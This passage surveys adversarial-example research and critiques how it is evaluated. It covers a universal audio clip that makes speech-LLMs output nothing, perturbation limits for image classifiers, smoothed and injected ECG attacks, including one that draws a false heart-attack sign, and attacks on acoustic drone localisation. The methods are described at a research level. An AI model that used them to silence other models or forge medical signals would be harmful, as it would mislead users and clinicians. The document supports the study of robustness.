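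In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) avoided having to align a perturbation with speech by playing a short clip before the speech. They searched for a clip that maximizes the probability that the model's first token is its end-of-output token, so that the model writes nothing. The table gives the share of new recordings for which a single clip had this effect, with greedy decoding and with beam search.

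| Clip length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

Testing only with greedy decoding would have greatly overestimated the effect of the 3.2-second clip on Granite-Speech. The method also fits the definition of an adversarial example only loosely. The speech is unchanged and people hear the same words, but they may also hear several seconds of added sound, with no simultaneous speech to mask it.

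When Schwarzer and colleagues required a universal perturbation to be inaudible, it made the denoisers' output only slightly worse, even though they gave the attacker the same background noise and room for every recording. The masking limit explains much of this. A universal perturbation has to stay below the masking threshold in every recording, so the limit at each moment and frequency is the lowest threshold among them. If three recordings have thresholds of 50, 42 and 5 dB, the limit is 5 dB. With enough recordings, nearly every moment falls in a pause in at least one of them, where only the background noise can hide the perturbation.

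A limit on peak amplitude stays the same during pauses in speech, which allows the perturbations of Neekhara and of Ziv to be much larger. Neekhara and colleagues call their perturbation "quasi-imperceptible", but they did not run a listening test, and a listener would probably hear it during a pause.

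## Applying the method to images, medical signals and sensors

A gradient search works on any model that takes a list of numbers as input and has a loss with a usable gradient. The signed gradient steps, the clipping to a limit ε and the checks for a failed search are the same for images, heart traces and sensor readings as for sound. But the numbers stand for brightness or voltage, so the tester has to choose a new ε and decide who judges whether the input still means the same thing. A viewer can judge a photograph, and a cardiologist can judge a heart trace. Some sensor readings never reach a person, so the tester has to base their limit on something other than human judgment.

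### The limit of 8/255 for images

An image file usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a popular test set, contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck". Robustness tests on it usually let each number change by at most 8, or 3.1% of the range. After the software divides the pixel values by 255, the peak limit is 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained classifiers against a PGD search under this limit, with ten steps of 2/255 from a random start.

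The limit is a convention. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2018 that image researchers had mostly settled on norms, particularly the peak norm, despite some debate. They used the peak norm for audio to follow that practice. The limit also varies between benchmarks. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the usual limit is 4/255. Another CIFAR-10 benchmark limits the L2 norm to 0.5, whereas changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74.

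A shared convention makes results comparable. Results from the speech studies rarely are, because the studies use many different perturbation limits. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models listed on RobustBench in July 2026 with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model on each dataset.

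| Dataset | Peak limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Even the best model on the leaderboard fails on about a quarter of these tiny photographs and is also less accurate on unaltered ones. The newest entry dates from 2024, so stronger models may now exist.

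Some of these failures may not be mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best classifier got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each one. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the classifier, so the perturbation had turned the object into something else. Leaving out the invalid images raises the classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

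The panel was weak because it had only three raters, all from the research team. The classifier also misclassifies about 630 of the test images without any attack, so some of the 727 may already have been hard to recognise. But the raters did about 25% worse on the attacked versions than on the originals, which shows that the perturbations often affected people too.

This problem may grow as models become more robust. In earlier work, perturbations computed on robust networks fooled people more easily than those computed on ordinary ones. A limit of 8/255 can therefore be adequate for testing an ordinary classifier but too loose for a robust one.

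### A limit on perceived difference

A pixel limit also excludes many changes that nobody would notice. If a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, a pixel at a black-and-white edge can change by the full 255 steps, yet the picture looks the same.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, limit a measure of perceived difference instead. The measure, LPIPS, passes both images through an image network, rescales the values inside each layer so that large layers don't dominate, and joins them into one long vector φ. The distance between the images is

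d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

One of their attacks maximises the margin loss minus a penalty, λ · max(0, d − ε). Like the masking penalty used on speech, it is zero when the distance d, here LPIPS, is within the limit ε. They also adapted PGD to LPIPS, which requires an approximate numerical search at every step to bring the image back within the limit. For a limit on pixel changes, simple clipping is enough.

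In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk with seven kinds of perturbation, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements of how visible the changes were. Adversarial training under an LPIPS limit also defended against a wider range of attacks than training under a peak or L2 limit. The tests used a 100-class subset of ImageNet and five kinds of attack, including small shifts and changes of colour, and counted an image as correct only if the model withstood all five. Accuracy was 32.5% with the LPIPS limit, 12.3% with the L2 limit and 0.5% with the peak limit.

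However, LPIPS is a neural network, and a gradient search can exploit its errors. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes tests with a reference image and two distorted copies. An imperceptible change to the copy more similar to the reference often made learned measures rank it as the less similar one. That error would make a limit too strict. The opposite error, scoring a visible change as small, would make the limit too loose, and an attack under an LPIPS limit pushes toward this error. A tester who uses LPIPS therefore still needs to show the final images to people.

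### One step on images and many on speech

A single step along the sign of the gradient fools an ordinary image classifier on most pictures, but it failed to make DeepSpeech output a chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner saw this as preliminary evidence that adversarial examples for audio differ from those for images, where the loss is close enough to linear for one step to work.

The type of signal is only part of the explanation, because the image test is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. One step is also not enough against an image classifier trained to resist it. FGSM is therefore a reasonable quick check of an undefended image model, but it is unsuitable for ranking defended ones.

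### Heart traces and square waves

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage at the skin, often several hundred times a second. Doctors read it as a line on a chart, which makes some small changes much easier to see. PGD tends to push the perturbation at each sample to +ε or −ε, which looks like faint speckle in a photograph. On a chart, the line runs flat for a few samples and then jumps to the other level, like a square wave. The heart does not produce such edges, so a cardiologist recognises them as artefacts.

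Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, solved this by smoothing the perturbation inside the search. The search adjusts a list of numbers θ, and the software adds a smoothed version of it to the recording:

x + (1/m) · Σᵢ θ ∗ Kᵢ

Each Kᵢ is a set of bell-shaped weights that add up to 1, and convolution with it replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The team used five sets, covering 5 to 19 samples. As a simpler example, an equal average over five samples turns a jump in θ from −10 to 10 into a gradual rise of −10, −6, −2, 2, 6, 10. A weighted average stays within the range of the values averaged, so clipping θ to ±10 also keeps the smoothed perturbation within ±10.

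The gradient passes through the averaging, so the search is for slow changes that fool the model. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation would instead remove whatever part of the attack depended on rapid changes. The search started from a PGD perturbation and took 40 further steps on θ.

Researchers attacked a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition for classifying heart recordings from a single pair of electrodes. The classes were normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then judged the results.

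| Question | PGD | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Do the original and altered traces belong to the same class? | – | Yes for 246.5 of 250 pairs, on average |
| Which trace in the pair is the altered one? | 95% correct | 62% correct |

Smoothing made the perturbations much harder to spot, but clinicians still saw some of them, so the paper's term "indistinguishable" is too strong. With the correction for guessing used in listening tests, the clinicians' score of 62% means they saw the change in about 24% of pairs. The specialist scored 65%, which over 100 pairs is three standard errors above chance. The finding that the diagnosis stayed the same supports the weaker claim that the examples preserve meaning. This evidence would be stronger if the clinicians had diagnosed each trace separately, because seeing two nearly identical traces side by side encourages the answer "same".

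In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) gave three cardiologists 48 shuffled ECG traces, 12 originals and three altered versions of each, and asked them to diagnose each one. All three gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. They had relied mainly on the intervals between heartbeats, which the perturbations hardly affected.

One of the three versions used an L2 penalty, one penalised roughness, and one penalised both. Roughness here is the variance of δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁, the change in the perturbation from one sample to the next. In a separate test, 57 people without medical training compared altered traces with the originals, and judged the roughness-only version closer than the L2 version in 81% of comparisons. But the cardiologists diagnosed the L2 version correctly too, so smoothing matters more for claiming that nobody would become suspicious than for claiming that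 the model misread a trace that doctors read correctly.

*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) alters a learned summary of the recording instead of its individual samples, then uses a decoder to turn the summary back into a trace. The rationale is that the decoder produces plausible heartbeats. As with attacks on speech features, the tester then has no simple limit on how far each sample can move.

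Smoothed perturbations still work on recent models. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, tested them on a network that reads standard 12-lead recordings, which show the heart's activity from twelve angles. The F1 score combines the share of the model's diagnoses that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Defence | F1, no attack | F1, smoothed attack |
|---|---|---|
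| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, a denoiser | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on this attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

The median filter barely helps, since it removes sudden spikes and these perturbations have none. CPR, the paper's own method, trains the network to rely on the parts of the trace that contain the waves of each heartbeat. The paper says that CPR matches the "certified robustness" of randomised smoothing, but the two equal scores come from a single attack, which is not enough to certify robustness. The best defence trained the network on the same attack used in the test, so its score may not carry over to other attacks.

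### When the perturbation draws a symptom

A smooth perturbation can also be too realistic. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) built a universal perturbation for 12-lead ECG recordings, with all its energy below 15 hertz. It could shift the trace by up to 100 microvolts in some leads and 200 in others, compared with the 10 microvolts they describe as the standard limit. It fooled the model it was built on in 82.5% of cases, and 90.2% of the successful attacks produced a diagnosis of heart attack.

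The perturbation did this by raising the ST segment, the stretch of the trace just after each heartbeat's main spike. Doctors commonly suspect a heart attack when this segment rises by about 100 microvolts, or about 200 in certain chest leads, so the limits allowed a change large enough to count as a sign of one. A doctor reading the altered trace may well make the same diagnosis as the model, in which case the model has made no mistake.

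The paper presents this as a strength because the forgery could deceive doctors as well as software. That is a real danger if someone can tamper with medical records, but it is little evidence of whether the model is less reliable than a doctor. The clinical check had the same flaw, since cardiologists confirmed that the changes looked like plausible ST elevation, while testing the model requires them to confirm that the correct diagnosis has not changed.

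### Sensors without a human observer

If no person perceives the input, a listening or viewing test serves no purpose. An attacker could then use a very large perturbation, which a limit borrowed from images or speech would wrongly exclude. The limit has to be based on what the sensor can receive, what an attacker can emit, or what an automatic detector would flag.

Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025), in *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, use all three. Microphones around their drone pick up the sound of its own rotors and the reflections from the walls, and a neural network uses these recordings to estimate the drone's position in the room. The attacker places a loudspeaker in the room and plays one fixed sound, which has to mislead the drone wherever it is.

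The sound is a sum of sine waves:

s(t) = Σₖ aₖ · sin(2πkt)

The search adjusts only the amplitudes aₖ, with the gradient running back through the localisation network and a learned model of the room's echoes. The physics of the rotors and the loudspeaker sets most of the limits:

- The frequencies k must fit a whole number of times into the rotor cycle. The rotor sound repeats, so the drone could easily detect a sound with a different rhythm.
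- They must lie between 50 and 2,000 hertz, a range that the team considers plausible for the loudspeaker.
- Penalties limit the amplitude and power at the loudspeaker. The level at the microphones changes as the drone moves, and the attacker can't control it.

With positions scaled from 0 to 1 across the room, the attack raised the average error from 4.9% to 37.4% under its loosest limits. Always guessing the centre of a square room would give an error of 29% per coordinate, or 41% measured as a distance, so the attacked estimate was close to useless. White noise with up to half the standard deviation of the original signal raised the error to only 14.7%. In some targeted tests, the network placed the drone near a spot the attacker had chosen, almost regardless of its true position. All the tests used simulated room acoustics, without a flying drone.

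The rule about rhythm is based on an argument about what a detector could notice rather than on a measured detection rate. A tester can make such a rule precise by building the detector, setting its threshold on normal readings and requiring the perturbation to go undetected. The threshold can't be arbitrarily strict, because a detector that wrongly flags just 0.1% of normal readings raises about 86 false alarms a day if it checks one reading per second.

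Unlike a listener, the drone can also defend itself by changing its own sound. Shor and colleagues delay all the rotors by a known time j, which shifts the rotor sound but not the attacker's. At time j, the delayed rotors contribute the same value as the undelayed rotors did at time 0. Suppose that value is 0.30, and the attacker's sound contributes 0.05 at time 0 and 0.12 at time j. The microphone then measures 0.35 and 0.42, and the 0.07 difference comes entirely from the attacker. Repeating this for every delay recovers the attacker's waveform, apart from an unknown constant. The drone subtracts the recovered waveform, and the error falls below 6%.

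This defence takes several seconds and works only if the attacker's sound repeats unchanged, as the rule about rhythm requires in the study's attack. An attacker who knew about the defence could vary the sound from cycle to cycle, at some risk of detection. The study leaves such adaptive attackers to future work.

Chen and colleagues also studied a case in which the attacker can't edit the ECG file and must use electromagnetic interference to induce a voltage in the device. The device filters out frequencies below 0.05 hertz and the frequency of the mains supply (50 or 60 hertz), so the search removes them from the perturbation. The attacker doesn't know when the recording starts, so the search averages the loss over random time shifts. The team computed each perturbation from one recording and tested it on 100 others of the same class, with 200 random shifts each. For every pair of true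 and target classes, the perturbations produced the target diagnosis in at least 97% of trials.

Those perturbations lasted the whole recording, about 30 seconds. Shorter ones would lower the attacker's risk of being caught, but cutting the length to as little as five seconds greatly reduced success for most pairs of classes. The team simulated the injection because they lacked the equipment for a physical test. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) notes that noise has made such injection difficult in practice. A complete limit would therefore also include the voltage that a transmitter of a given power can induce at a given distance.

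### What to redefine for each input

| Input | Natural unit | Usual limit | Judge of validity | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Sample value, or decibels relative to the speech | Peak, SNR or masking threshold, with no standard value | Listeners | Reporting only an average SNR and missing hiss in the pauses |
| Photograph | Steps of 1/255 | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet | Viewers | Assuming that the limit guarantees an unchanged label |
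| Heart trace in a file | Microvolts | About 10 microvolts, with smoothing | Cardiologists who diagnose each trace separately | Drawing a genuine sign of disease |
| Heart monitor under interference | Induced voltage and duration | No standard; the frequencies that the filters pass | The device's filters and signal checks | Assuming that the attacker can induce any voltage at the right moment |
| Drone microphones | Amplitude and power at the loudspeaker | No standard; 50 to 2,000 hertz, in rhythm with the rotors | A detector with a stated false-alarm rate | Calling a sound undetectable without building the detector |
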